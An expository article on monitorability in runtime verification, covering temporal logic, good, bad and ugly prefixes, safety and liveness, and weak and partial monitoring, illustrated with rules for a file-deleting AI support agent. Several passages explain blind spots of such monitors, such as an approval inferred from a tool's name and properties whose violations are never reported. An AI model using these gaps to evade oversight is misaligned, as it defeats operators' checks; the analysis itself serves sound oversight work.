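# Monitorability of Temporal Requirements and Its Competing Definitions

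## What a monitor sees and what it can conclude

Runtime verification checks a computer system against a stated requirement while the system runs. A program called a monitor reads the system's events as they occur and reports whether the requirement holds. Model checking, a related method, examines every run that a model of the system allows. A monitor examines only the current run and needs no model. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore recommend monitoring for black-box systems, whose inner workings nobody has described.

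At any point, a monitor has observed only a finite part of the run, but most requirements concern the whole run, including what has not happened yet. Loosely speaking, a requirement is monitorable if finite observation can settle it. Researchers have made this idea precise in several ways, and their definitions disagree about ordinary requirements.

### Events, runs and prefixes

An event is one step of the system as the monitor receives it. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) treats an event as the set of propositions (basic statements such as "this step deletes a file") that are true at that step. A run, or trace, is an infinite sequence of events. A prefix is the finite part of a run observed so far, including the empty prefix before the first event.

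Runs are treated as infinite even though every real system eventually stops. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that in monitoring only the observation is finite. A monitor attached to a server has seen the beginning of a long run, which is different from a short run that has ended. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, represent programs that terminate as infinite runs too, by repeating the final state forever.

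A property is the set of runs that meet a requirement. Monitoring is then a membership problem in which the monitor has to use only a prefix of a run to decide whether the run belongs to the set.

What counts as an event depends on what someone chose to log. An AI agent, for example, is a language model that can call outside tools such as a mailbox or a file system. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's trace as the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and their results, excluding the model's internal reasoning. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step as the tool's name, its arguments, the result and the step's position in the sequence.

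The choice can change what the monitor reports. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through an existing monitor to check the rule that every destructive action needs an earlier approval. One run had four tool calls: a database search, a read, a call named "confirm_for_deletion" and a deletion. The researchers' translation dropped the first two calls, labeled the third an "approval" because of the tool's name, and labeled the fourth a "destructive action". The monitor reported no violation because the approval came first. Most of the recorded runs contain no approvals. On such a run, a monitor for the same rule flags every deletion, including any that a person approved outside the log.

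### Eight requirements on a support agent

Take an AI agent that answers customers' support tickets and can also change files on the company's server. Its operator might want the following.

- R1: never delete a file without earlier approval.
- R2: a backup is eventually written.
- R3: every ticket is eventually answered.
- R4: every ticket is answered within 60 seconds.
- R5: every deleted file was approved by someone entitled to approve that file.
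- R6: replies to one customer do not depend on another customer's secrets.
- R7: at every point the operator is able to stop the agent.
- R8: the long-run average answer time is below 20 seconds.

R1 to R3 are the easiest to start with because they depend only on the order of events. Suppose the log records one action per event: *ticket* (a new ticket arrives), *answer*, *approve*, *delete*, *backup*, or something else that none of the three requirements mentions. R1 is deliberately crude, so any earlier approval counts, whichever file it was for. R5 covers matching approvals to files. In an equally crude reading of R3, one answer settles every open ticket.

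### Writing requirements in temporal logic

Such requirements are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas combine propositions with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and with operators that refer to later positions in the run. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first event.

- G, "always": $G\,\neg delete$ is true if no event from now on is a deletion.
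- F, "eventually": $F\,backup$ is true if this event or some later one is a backup. This is R2.
- X, "next": $X\,approve$ is true if the next event is an approval.
- U, "until": $\neg delete \;U\; approve$ is true if an approval comes at some point and no event before it is a deletion.

The formula $\varphi \,U\, \psi$ is true at position $i$ if $\psi$ is true at some position $k \ge i$ and $\varphi$ is true at every position from $i$ up to but not including $k$. The formula $F\psi$ is short for $true \,U\, \psi$, and $G\varphi$ is short for $\neg F \neg\varphi$.

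The until formula looks like R1 but demands too much. An agent that never deletes anything and never receives an approval has done nothing wrong, yet its run breaks the formula, because the approval never comes. The "weak until" operator W removes that demand:

$$\varphi \,W\, \psi \;=\; G\varphi \,\vee\, (\varphi \,U\, \psi)$$

R1 is therefore $\neg delete \;W\; approve$, and R3 is $G(ticket \to F\,answer)$. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas that engineers commonly need, lists R1's shape as "precedence", R2's as "existence" and R3's as "response".

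### Good prefixes, bad prefixes and three verdicts

A prefix is good for a property if all its infinite continuations meet the requirement, and bad if all of them break it. The terms come from Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. Bauer and colleagues turn them into a verdict for every prefix $u$ and formula $\varphi$, where $\Sigma^\omega$ is the set of all infinite sequences of events:

$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{satisfied} & \text{if } uw \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ for every } w \in \Sigma^\omega \\ \text{violated} & \text{if } uw \text{ breaks } \varphi \text{ for every } w \in \Sigma^\omega \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

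A monitor is sound if its conclusive verdicts, "satisfied" and "violated", are always correct. The continuation $w$ can be any sequence of events, including one that this agent could never produce. Bollig lists this among the assumptions of classical runtime verification, along with the assumption that the monitor sees every proposition. Someone who knows more about the system can rule out some continuations, which may turn an "unknown" verdict into a conclusive one.

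A monitor needs a third verdict besides "true" and "false" because the events so far may not settle whether a requirement is met. Bauer and colleagues give an example from C++, where programs set up certain objects before their main part begins, in an order that the language leaves undefined. A thread that starts too early may rely on a lock that does not exist yet. The requirement is therefore $\neg spawn \;U\; init$, which means that no thread may be spawned until initialisation is complete. Before either event occurs, the requirement could still be satisfied or violated. Their monitor for this formula has three states, one for each verdict. It starts in "unknown", moves to "violated" if *spawn* occurs first or to "satisfied" if *init* occurs first, and then stays there.

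A monitor never has to withdraw a conclusive verdict. Suppose $u$ is a good prefix, so every infinite continuation of $u$ meets the requirement, and the system then produces more events $v$. Any infinite continuation $uvw$ of $uv$ is also a continuation of $u$, so it meets the requirement, and $uv$ is therefore good as well. The same argument works for bad prefixes, so the monitor can stop once it has given a conclusive verdict. An "unknown" verdict, however, may change after one event or last forever.

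The verdict on a compound formula does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first event, $F\,answer$ and $F\,\neg answer$ are both unknown, but their disjunction is already satisfied because any first event makes one of them true. The two parts of $F\,backup \vee F\,\neg ticket$ are also unknown, but so is the whole, because a run of nothing but tickets would violate it. A monitor that only combines its parts' verdicts can therefore miss conclusions that the prefix already supports. Amjad and colleagues, whose example this adapts, avoid the problem by computing with sets of prefixes instead of single verdicts.

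### R1, R2 and R3 by hand

The prefix *ticket, delete* is bad for R1 because every run that begins this way contains a deletion with no approval before it. Every run that breaks R1 has a bad prefix, which ends at the first unapproved deletion. R1 also has good prefixes, such as *ticket, approve*, because the crude reading of R1 allows any deletion after an approval. But if an agent runs forever without an approval or a deletion, its run satisfies R1 and has no good prefix.

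R2, by contrast, has good prefixes but no bad ones. The prefix *ticket, backup* is good because nothing can undo the fact that a backup occurred, and every run that meets R2 has a good prefix. No prefix is bad, because any prefix without a backup could continue with one. If the agent never writes a backup, the run breaks R2, but the monitor's verdict stays "unknown".

Elkoussy and Perez's tool checks each proposed tool call against the prefix before the call runs, but it defers "eventually" rules until the session ends, since nothing before then can refute them. This is reasonable if sessions end and the monitor detects that they have, but it is less useful for an agent that runs for months.

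R3 has no good or bad prefixes. If a prefix $u$ is followed by *answer* forever, every ticket in $u$ gets an answer and no new ticket arrives, so R3 holds and $u$ is not bad. If $u$ is followed by *ticket* forever, those new tickets never get an answer, so R3 fails and $u$ is not good. This is true whatever $u$ contains, so the verdict is "unknown" after every prefix of every run. Amjad and colleagues give the same proof for requests and acknowledgements, and conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for the property. That seems right to me, given their assumptions that verdicts are irrevocable and that nothing is known about which continuations are possible.

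### Safety, co-safety and liveness

A property is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix. It is a co-safety property (sometimes called a "guarantee" property) if every run that meets it has a good prefix. R1 is a safety property, R2 is a co-safety property, and R3 is neither. $X\,approve$ is both, because the second event determines whether the run meets it or breaks it.

The word "every" matters in both definitions. The strong formula $\neg delete \;U\; approve$ has bad prefixes, but it is not a safety property, because a run with neither deletions nor approvals violates it without having a bad prefix. The strong formula and R1 have exactly the same good and bad prefixes, so one monitor works for both. They differ only on the run where neither event ever happens, which satisfies R1 but violates the strong formula. On that run, the monitor's verdict stays "unknown"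 forever.

Alpern and Schneider gave liveness its standard definition. Informally, a liveness property requires that something good happens eventually. Formally, it is a property that no prefix can rule out:

$$\text{for every finite } u \text{ there is an infinite } w \text{ such that } uw \text{ meets the requirement}$$

R2 and R3 are both liveness properties, and their "guaranteed service" example is essentially R3. A monitor can never report "violated" for a liveness property, but it can still report "satisfied" for R2, so liveness alone does not make monitoring useless.

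Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The strong until formula splits this way into R1 and $F\,approve$. The safety part can always be the smallest safety property that contains the original. With this choice, the violations a sound monitor can report are exactly the violations of the safety part. For R3, the smallest such property is the set of all runs, which no run can violate.

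### Büchi automata

Algorithms need a finite description of these infinite sets, and the standard one is the Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states, some marked as accepting, that changes state at each event. It may have several possible moves at an event, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of moves visits accepting states infinitely often. An automaton for R3 needs only two states, "nothing open" (accepting) and "ticket open". A *ticket* event moves it to the second state and an *answer* event moves it back to the first. If a ticket is never answered, the automaton eventually stays in "ticket open" forever and rejects the run. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying it. Properties that a Büchi automaton can recognise are called omega-regular.

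### The order of the decisions

The other five requirements raise questions that we cannot answer with good and bad prefixes alone. Does the 60-second limit in R4 supply the bad prefixes that R3 lacks, and what must the monitor know about time? Can a finite machine check R5 when there is no limit on the number of files? For R6, can a single run show that a reply depended on a secret? Which events would count as evidence about R7, given that it concerns an ability the operator may never use? What can any finite series of answer times establish about the average in R8?

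The classical test is the best place to start when deciding whether a requirement can be monitored. It checks whether every prefix can still lead to a conclusive verdict. The operator then decides whether the job needs that guarantee, a stronger one, or only a weaker one. The requirement's place in a standard classification often shows whether it meets the chosen guarantee. Where it does not, an algorithm can decide, though this takes more computation. The next step is to account for which runs the system can produce and which events the monitor misses. Deadlines, data, randomness and averages, comparisons between runs, and claims about what the system could do then each need separate treatment. If detection still falls short, the operator can consider blocking the offending action before it happens, which may be the better plan anyway for an agent that can delete files.

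## The classical test: can every prefix still lead to a verdict?

Monitors usually run alongside the system they watch and use some of its computing time. That time is wasted once a monitor can no longer reach a verdict, and Camerlo and Dagnino (2026), in *The Complexity of Being Monitorable*, give this as the reason for defining monitorability. A monitor for R3 would waste computing time from the start, because it could never reach a verdict.

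Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks gave the first formal definition in 2006. As Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, explains, it is relative to a prefix $u$ that the monitor has already seen. A property is monitorable with respect to $u$ if

$$\text{there is a finite } v \text{ such that } uv \text{ is good or bad}$$

This helps someone with a monitor already running, who wants to know whether to keep it on. Before deployment, nobody knows which prefix the system will produce. Bauer and colleagues therefore made the condition a test of the whole property in 2007:

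$$\text{for every finite } u \text{ there is a finite } v \text{ such that } uv \text{ is good or bad}$$

This is classical monitorability. The continuation $v$ may depend on $u$, may be empty, and may contain any events. The test guarantees only that a verdict remains possible, so a monitor may never reach one.

*Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) calls this condition "strong" monitorability, but Amjad and colleagues use "strong" for a stricter condition.

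### Ugly prefixes

A prefix is ugly if no finite continuation makes it good or bad, and a property passes the test exactly when it has no ugly prefix. Bauer and colleagues chose the word "ugly" to go with Kupferman and Vardi's "good" and "bad".

Every extension $uv$ of an ugly prefix $u$ is also ugly, because any continuation of $uv$ is also a continuation of $u$, and no continuation of $u$ is good or bad. A monitor's output can therefore become permanent in up to three ways, as "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". The operator can switch the monitor off in all three cases, but gets no answer in the third.

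An "unknown" verdict alone does not make a prefix ugly. The C++ monitor described earlier starts in "unknown" but can still reach either verdict.

A variation on an example of Bauer's separates the two definitions. The formula $GF\,backup$ means that backups occur infinitely often, since at every point another one still lies ahead. Now consider

$$ticket \;\wedge\; X\,GF\,backup$$

This property requires the first event to be a ticket and backups to keep coming after that. If the first event is an answer, the monitor reports a violation at once, so the property is monitorable with respect to the empty prefix. If the first event is a ticket, no finite observation can settle whether backups will continue forever, so the prefix *ticket* is ugly. The property therefore fails the test, even though its monitor catches some violations.

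### Four formulas

$G\,p$ passes the test. A prefix that contains an event where $p$ is false is already bad, and adding such an event makes any other prefix bad. $F\,p$ also passes, because adding an event where $p$ is true makes any prefix good.

Every safety property passes the test by similar reasoning. Suppose $u$ is not good. Then some infinite continuation of $u$ breaks the requirement, and by the definition of safety that run has a bad prefix. If the bad prefix is no longer than $u$, then $u$ is bad too. If it is longer, it extends $u$ to a verdict, as the test requires. Swapping "good" and "bad" proves the same for co-safety properties, so R1 and R2 both pass.

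The formula $G(request \to F\,answer)$ is R3 with requests in place of tickets. It has no good or bad prefixes, so every prefix, including the empty one, is ugly.

Many failures like this are easy to spot. Suppose a requirement concerns only the long run, so that replacing, adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a run meets it. "Infinitely many backups" is an example. If at least one run meets the requirement and at least one breaks it, then either run can follow any prefix $u$, with opposite results, so every prefix is ugly. The average in R8 also ignores finite beginnings, so R8 may fail in the same way.

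The fourth formula is less obvious:

$$((p \vee q)\;U\;r) \;\vee\; G\,p$$

To give it a meaning, let $p$ be "the agent is in read-only mode", $q$ "the agent is in trial mode" and $r$ "the operator signs off". The agent may then stay in read-only mode forever. If it ever leaves that mode before a sign-off, it may use only trial and read-only mode until the sign-off, which must eventually come. Every prefix falls under one of these cases:

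- The operator has signed off, and the agent was in one of the two permitted modes at every event before that. The prefix is good.
- Before any sign-off, there was an event at which the agent was in neither permitted mode and the operator did not sign off. The prefix is bad.
- The agent has been in a permitted mode throughout and the operator has not signed off. The verdict is "unknown", but a sign-off at the next event would make the prefix good, and a forbidden mode without a sign-off would make it bad.

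No prefix is ugly, so the property passes the test. It is not a safety property, because an agent that stays in trial mode forever without a sign-off violates it, yet any prefix of that run could still be extended with a sign-off that satisfies it. It is not a co-safety property either, because an agent that stays in read-only mode forever satisfies it without producing a good prefix. Bauer and colleagues use this formula to argue against what they call the popular belief that monitoring is suitable only for safety properties.

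They also point out a drawback. If a safety monitor never reports a violation over an infinite run, the run met the requirement, so a long silence is at least somewhat reassuring. Here the monitor outputs "unknown" forever on both the all-read-only run, which meets the requirement, and the all-trial run, which breaks it, so the operator cannot tell from the silence which of them is happening.

Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from the survey behind the Specification Patterns catalogue. Of these formulas, 43 fail the test because their monitors have only one state, "unknown", like the monitor for R3. The other 54 pass because their monitors have no ugly dead end. None of the 97 is a mixed case like the ticket-and-backups formula above. Algorithms can decide whether a formula passes, though this can take a lot of computation.

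### Combining requirements

If two properties pass the test, so do their complements, their intersection and their union. Bauer proves this, as do Amjad and colleagues, who checked their proofs with the Isabelle proof assistant.

The complement of a property $P$ is the set of runs that break it. A good prefix for $P$ is a bad prefix for the complement, and vice versa, so both have the same ugly prefixes.

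To show that the intersection of $P$ and $Q$ passes, let $u$ be any prefix. Because $P$ passes, some continuation $uv$ is good or bad for $P$. If $uv$ is bad for $P$, it is also bad for the intersection. If $uv$ is good for $P$, then because $Q$ passes, some further continuation $uvx$ is good or bad for $Q$. If $uvx$ is bad for $Q$, it is bad for the intersection. If $uvx$ is good for $Q$, it is good for the intersection, because it extends $uv$ and is therefore also good for $P$.

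The union follows because a run belongs to $P \cup Q$ exactly when it does not belong to both complements.

R1 and R2 together illustrate the argument. After *ticket*, neither requirement has a verdict. Adding *approve* settles R1, and then adding *backup* settles R2, so *ticket, approve, backup* is good for the pair. These closure rules also imply that every Boolean combination of safety and co-safety properties passes the classical test, including the read-only formula above, which is the union of a safety property and a co-safety property.

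The rules cover only finite combinations. For each number $i$, let $P_i$ be the requirement that the event $a$ occurs at least $i$ times. Each $P_i$ passes the test, since adding $i$ copies of $a$ to any prefix makes it good. A run meets all the $P_i$ only if $a$ occurs infinitely often, and that requirement fails the test. The proof for two properties does not work here because it would have to extend the prefix again for each new $P_i$, so it would never produce a finite prefix that is good for all of them.

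Diekert and Leucker (2014), in *Topology, monitorable properties and runtime verification*, proved a partial substitute, which Camerlo and Dagnino restate. Their result for infinite runs is that a property is monitorable if it is both the intersection of one list of monitorable properties and the union of another, even if both lists are infinite. It follows that "infinitely many $a$" is not the union of any list of monitorable properties. It is the intersection of the $P_i$, so if it were also such a union, it would be monitorable, which it is not.

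### The boundary of a property

Diekert and Leucker also found a geometric form of the test. A property is monitorable exactly when its boundary is nowhere dense.

Two runs count as close together if they agree for a long time before they first differ. The runs that begin with a prefix $u$ form a neighbourhood, and a longer prefix gives a smaller one. A prefix is good if its neighbourhood lies entirely inside the property, and bad if it lies entirely outside. The boundary consists of the runs with no good or bad prefix. Every neighbourhood around such a run, however small, contains both runs that meet the requirement and runs that break it, so these are exactly the runs on which the monitor outputs "unknown" forever.

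A set is nowhere dense if every neighbourhood contains a smaller one that misses the set. A straight line in a plane is nowhere dense, because any disc centred on the line contains a smaller disc that doesn't touch it. The rational numbers are not nowhere dense among the real numbers, since every interval contains some of them. For a monitor, the condition means that whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation guarantees that the run is not on the boundary, whatever happens afterwards.

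The boundary of R1 contains the runs with neither a deletion nor an approval. Either event takes a run out of the boundary, so R1 passes the test. The boundary of R3 contains all runs, so no event can take a run out of it and R3 fails. Amjad and colleagues prove that a prefix is ugly exactly when all its infinite continuations lie in the requirement's boundary.

Camerlo and Dagnino suggest measuring how far a property is from being monitorable by the size of its boundary's interior, which here is the set of runs that have an ugly prefix. For R3, this set contains every run, while for $ticket \wedge X\,GF\,backup$ it contains only the runs that begin with a ticket.

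They also show that every monitorable property consists of an open set (here, a co-safety property) plus a nowhere dense set of extra runs. For R1, the co-safety part contains the runs where an approval comes before any deletion, and the extra runs are those with neither event. The extra runs can form an arbitrarily complicated set, because every subset of a nowhere dense set is monitorable. This freedom causes the definition's most serious problem.

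### Events that never happen

Suppose a system produces only the events $a$ and $b$, and let $L$ be any set of its runs, however hard to monitor. Add a third event, $c$, to the list of events that could in principle appear in the log, without changing $L$. No run containing $c$ belongs to $L$, so any prefix becomes bad once $c$ follows it, and $L$ passes the test.

*A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) describes the resulting monitor, which has three states. It starts in "unknown" and moves to "violated" if $c$ occurs, but it can never reach "satisfied". If the system never produces $c$, the monitor never reports a verdict. The runs without $c$ are nowhere dense among all the runs, like a line in a plane, so every set of them is monitorable. Bauer had already noted that the same automaton can fail the test over two events and pass it over three.

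The trick works only if the new event settles the requirement. It doesn't work on R3 when R3 is written as the formula $G(ticket \to F\,answer)$, because the formula allows extra events of other types and still has no conclusive prefix.

But sensible requirements can pass in the same empty way without any artificial event. Change R3 to "every ticket is eventually answered, unless the operator shuts the agent down at some point":

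$$G(ticket \to F\,answer) \;\vee\; F\,shutdown$$

This requirement passes the test because a shutdown makes any prefix good. Its monitor can report "satisfied" after a shutdown, but it can never report that a ticket will go unanswered. Amjad and colleagues use the same construction to show that some monitorable properties are not Boolean combinations of safety and co-safety properties.

Joining requirements with "and" can also hide a failure. "Never delete a file, and eventually answer every ticket" passes the test because any prefix becomes bad once a file is deleted, but the monitor checks only the part about deletion. R1 and R3 together fail, because after an approval R1 can no longer be broken and only R3 is left to decide. An operator therefore learns more by testing each requirement separately than by testing them together.

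Diekert and colleagues generalise the trick from single events to short sequences. If there is a finite sequence $f$ such that every run containing $f$ meets the requirement, or every run containing $f$ breaks it, the requirement passes the test, and a monitor can wait for $f$. Their example is text in 7-bit ASCII, which has 33 non-printable characters. A monitor for printable text could pick one of the 33, wait for it, and ignore all other errors. They conclude that the smallest monitor is rarely the best, and that the challenge is to construct useful monitors.

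### One sequence that settles everything

They also prove that something close to this waiting game is present in every property that has a finite-state monitor. The classical test allows a different continuation $v$ for each prefix. Diekert and colleagues show that if the monitor has $n$ states, a single sequence $w$ of at most $(n-1)^2$ events works for all of them:

$$\text{there is a finite } w \text{ such that, for every finite } x,\; xw \text{ is good or bad}$$

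They call $w$ a "reset word", a term from automata theory. To build it, we number the states that have no verdict yet and start with a sequence that takes the monitor from state 1 to a verdict. We then find where that sequence would take the monitor from state 2, append a shortest path from there to a verdict, and repeat this for the remaining states. A monitor that has reached a verdict stays there, so later additions don't affect the states already handled. There are at most $n-1$ additions, each with at most $n-1$ events.

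For R1 and R2 together, *approve, backup* is a reset word because, whatever the agent did earlier, those two events leave the pair either satisfied or already violated. Their monitor has five states, so the general bound would allow a reset word of up to 16 events. Unlike $f$, a reset word can lead to different verdicts after different prefixes.

For omega-regular properties, having a reset word is equivalent to passing the test. Outside that class, a property can pass without having a finite-state monitor. One example is the property that a run begins with one or more tickets, then exactly as many answers, then another ticket. Every prefix has a finite continuation that settles the verdict, but a monitor would have to compare two unbounded counts, which no finite-state machine can do.

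A reset word can also show that passing the test means little. For $L$ with the added event, the reset word is $c$ itself. For "never delete, and answer every ticket", it is *delete*, which carries no information about tickets.

Diekert and colleagues call the classical definition "not robust" because enlarging the set of events a property is defined over is enough to make it monitorable. They leave open whether there is a more robust notion that is still useful. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues start from the guarantees a monitor gives its user and treat monitorability as a spectrum, where weaker guarantees make more properties monitorable.

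## Choosing a stronger or a weaker guarantee

A requirement can pass the classical test and still leave its user without the answer they wanted. Aceto and colleagues show this with a system that produces only three events: *failure*, *success* and *recovery*. The requirement is that failure never occurs and success eventually does:

$$G\,\neg failure \;\wedge\; F\,success$$

This requirement passes the classical test because appending a failure to any prefix makes it bad. But a run in which recovery events continue forever violates the requirement, since success never comes. No sound monitor ever reports this violation, because success could still follow any finite number of recoveries. The requirement is therefore monitorable under the classical definition, but not under those in which a monitor must catch every violation.

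No monitor can confirm the requirement either, because a failure can follow any prefix, so no prefix is good. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues conclude in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties* that a monitor can recognise some violations and some satisfactions of the requirement, but the part about satisfactions is a slip, as one of their own examples shows.

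This monitor is good enough if the user only wants to hear about every failure. It doesn't report when success arrives, but a separate monitor for $F\,success$ would. No monitor can report that success will never come. It is therefore better to split this requirement and run two monitors, one that reports every failure and one that reports the first success. As long as either monitor is silent, the user knows that the event it reports has not happened yet.

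### Soundness and completeness

To compare such guarantees, Aceto and colleagues reduce a monitor to two sets of prefixes, those it accepts and those it rejects. The monitor accepts a run if it accepts some prefix of that run, and rejects a run if it rejects some prefix. It must give the same verdict on every extension of a prefix it has accepted or rejected, so verdicts are final. An ordinary finite automaton breaks this rule because the next event can take it out of an accepting state.

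A sound monitor gives only correct verdicts, so it can accept only good prefixes and reject only bad ones. The best sound monitor accepts all the good prefixes and rejects all the bad ones, so it gives every verdict that any other sound monitor gives. We can therefore determine whether any sound monitor can provide a given guarantee by looking only at the property's good and bad prefixes.

Soundness alone promises very little. A monitor that outputs "unknown" forever is sound for every property, including R3. Completeness concerns what a monitor misses:

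- A violation-complete monitor rejects every run that breaks the requirement.
- A satisfaction-complete monitor accepts every run that meets it.
- A complete monitor does both.

### From every run to some run

A property is completely monitorable if it has a sound and complete monitor. $X\,approve$ is an example, because the second event always settles it. If only finitely many different events can occur, every completely monitorable property is settled within some fixed number of events. If there were no such limit, there would be arbitrarily long prefixes without a verdict. Shortening such a prefix never produces a verdict, so the prefixes without a verdict form an infinite tree in which each prefix has finitely many successors. By König's lemma, this tree has an infinite branch. That branch is a run on which the monitor never reaches a verdict, so the monitor is not complete.

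Complete monitorability therefore suits requirements such as "the agent asks for approval within its first ten events". It excludes R1 and R2 because "never" and "eventually" set no limit on the number of events.

Violation-monitorability requires only that a sound monitor report every violation; it need not confirm satisfaction. The violation-monitorable properties are exactly the safety properties. If a sound monitor rejects every violating run, each of those runs has a rejected prefix, which must be bad because the monitor is sound. A property is a safety property when every violating run has a bad prefix. Conversely, the best monitor for a safety property rejects all its bad prefixes, so it misses no violation. By the same argument, the satisfaction-monitorable properties are exactly the co-safety properties.

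The same monitor can give different guarantees for different requirements. R1 and its strong version, $\neg delete \;U\; approve$, share a monitor and differ only on the run in which neither event happens, where the monitor never gives a verdict. Because that run satisfies R1, the monitor reports every violation of R1. The same run violates the strong version, so for that requirement the monitor reports every satisfaction instead. An operator who never receives a verdict can't interpret its absence without knowing which requirement the monitor is supposed to check.

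Classical monitorability comes next. Aceto and colleagues call it "persistently informative" because the monitor can still reach a verdict after every prefix. That verdict can be either satisfaction or violation, which can mislead someone who cares only about violations. For example, the earlier variant of R3 with a shutdown meets this definition, although its monitor can never report a violation.

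For such users, Aceto and colleagues define a version in which a rejection must remain possible after every prefix. The failure-and-success requirement meets this condition because a failure can always occur. R1 does not, because no deletion can break it after an approval. This is harmless because the monitor reports "satisfied" and can stop. A user can therefore ask whether, after every prefix, the monitor can still either report a violation or rule one out.

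The lowest useful level is weak monitorability, which requires only that some prefix leads to a verdict. Aceto and colleagues call this "informative". The requirement that recovery events occur only finitely often is not even weakly monitorable, because it depends only on long-run behavior.

Gorostiaga and Sánchez explain in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts* that Havelund and Peled approach the same question from the user's point of view. Havelund and Peled ask whether a finite prefix reveals the violation in all violating runs, some of them or none, and ask the same about satisfaction. For R1, finite prefixes reveal every violation and some satisfactions. For R2, they reveal no violations but every satisfaction, and for R3 they reveal no violations and no satisfactions.

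These labels show what the monitor can catch, but not whether it might reach a point after which it can never give a verdict. The failure-and-success requirement and $ticket \wedge X\,GF\,backup$ both have the labels "some" and "none", but only the first passes the classical test. The second fails because no verdict is possible once the first event is a ticket.

### The older view: only safety properties

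Early work on runtime verification set a stricter standard. In *Computational Analysis of Run-time Monitoring*, Kim, Kannan and colleagues (2002) call a property monitorable only if it is a safety property and its bad prefixes are recursively enumerable. The second condition means some program would eventually list each bad prefix.

Their example of a safety property that fails this condition uses the events 0, 1, $a$ and $b$. It permits infinite runs of 0s and 1s with at most one $a$ among them. It also permits runs of the form $x\,a\,y\,b\,b\,b\ldots$, where $x$ and $y$ are finite strings of 0s and 1s and the program encoded by $x$ halts on the input $y$. All other runs violate the property.

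Every violation appears in a finite prefix, either because the format is wrong or because a $b$ arrives after an $x$ and a $y$ for which the program runs forever. But to reject a run for the second reason, the monitor would have to establish that the program never halts, and no algorithm can do this for every such program.

If the program must instead *not* halt on $y$, a monitor can simulate it while reading the $b$'s and reject the run if the simulation halts. This property meets the definition, although the monitor may reject long after the first bad prefix. Computability makes no difference for omega-regular properties, because a finite automaton can recognise their bad prefixes.

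Others set much the same limit on which properties can be monitored. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* equates monitorable properties with safety properties and adds that monitoring a safety property can be arbitrarily hard. According to Aceto and colleagues, Viswanathan and Kim's *Foundations for the Run-Time Monitoring of Reactive Systems* (2005) also accepts only safety properties with recursively enumerable bad prefixes. Fred Schneider, who studied how monitors can prevent violations, likewise considered only safety properties.

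This focus had a practical reason. Kannan, Kim and colleagues, in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, recall that they wanted their tool to detect violations of safety properties. Every such violation shows in a finite prefix, so their language needed to refer only to the past. Its core logic has one temporal operator, which is true if one event has occurred and another has not occurred since. For instance, it can express "the operator has approved deletions and has not withdrawn the approval". The monitor never has to consider possible continuations, and the time it needs for each observation depends on the length of the formula but not on the length of the run.

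Kim and colleagues call it obvious that run-time monitoring cannot evaluate liveness properties. They are right about detecting violations but not about confirming satisfaction, as R2 shows. The older definition is best read as describing for which requirements a program can report every violation.

### Weak monitorability

A property is weakly monitorable if it has at least one good or bad prefix. This is Pnueli and Zaks's condition applied to the empty prefix, since every prefix extends the empty one. Pnueli and Zaks called a property non-monitorable only if no prefix could lead to a verdict. Aceto and colleagues therefore think the weak definition is closer than the classical one to what Pnueli and Zaks meant, although later papers often credit them with the classical definition.

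Amjad and colleagues separate the two definitions with the formula $GF\,a \vee X\,b$. For the support agent, we can write it as

$$GF\,backup \;\vee\; X\,approve$$

The requirement is that either backups never stop or the second event is an approval. If the second event is an approval, the prefix is good and the monitor reports "satisfied" at that point. If it is anything else, the requirement holds only if backups continue forever, so the prefix is ugly and the monitor never reports anything. The monitor can't report a violation, because endless backups could follow any prefix.

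*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) uses the similar formula $X\,p \vee GF\,p$ to show how much the choice of prefix matters. A verdict is still possible after any single event, but becomes impossible if $p$ does not hold at the second event.

The complement of a weakly monitorable property is also weakly monitorable, because taking the complement only swaps good and bad prefixes. Intersections can fail, however. Amjad and colleagues' counterexample, again with the agent's events, is

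$$P = GF\,backup \vee X\,approve \qquad Q = GF\,backup \vee X\,\neg approve$$

$P$ has a good prefix whenever the second event is an approval, and $Q$ has one whenever it is not. The second event can satisfy only one of these conditions, so a run that meets both $P$ and $Q$ must contain infinitely many backups. Conversely, any run with infinitely many backups meets both. The intersection is therefore $GF\,backup$, which has no good or bad prefix. Taking complements shows that unions fail too.

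This matters to an operator who tests requirements one at a time. After two events, one of the monitors for $P$ and $Q$ always reports "satisfied" while the other can no longer reach a verdict, so together they never determine whether the agent meets both requirements. This cannot happen under the classical definition, since the intersection of two classically monitorable properties is always monitorable.

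It is less clear how often the weaker definition helps in practice. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart turned 97 formulas into monitors, and every formula that fails the classical test also fails the weak one, because its monitor can only output "unknown".

### Partial monitoring

Engineers usually discard a requirement that fails the classical test. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) proposes keeping the monitor and adding a fourth verdict, "give up", for ugly prefixes. The monitor can then stop, freeing memory and computing time that may be scarce on a robot.

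Ferrando and Cardoso start from the ordinary finite-state monitor for an LTL formula. For each state labelled "unknown", their program checks whether any path leads to "satisfied" or "violated". If none does, it relabels the state "give up". This takes polynomial time in the size of the monitor, although the monitor can be far larger than the formula. Pnueli and Zaks had already suggested checking at run time whether the current prefix can still lead to a verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso check the monitor's states in advance, so their method also works for other specification languages whose monitors are finite-state machines of this kind.

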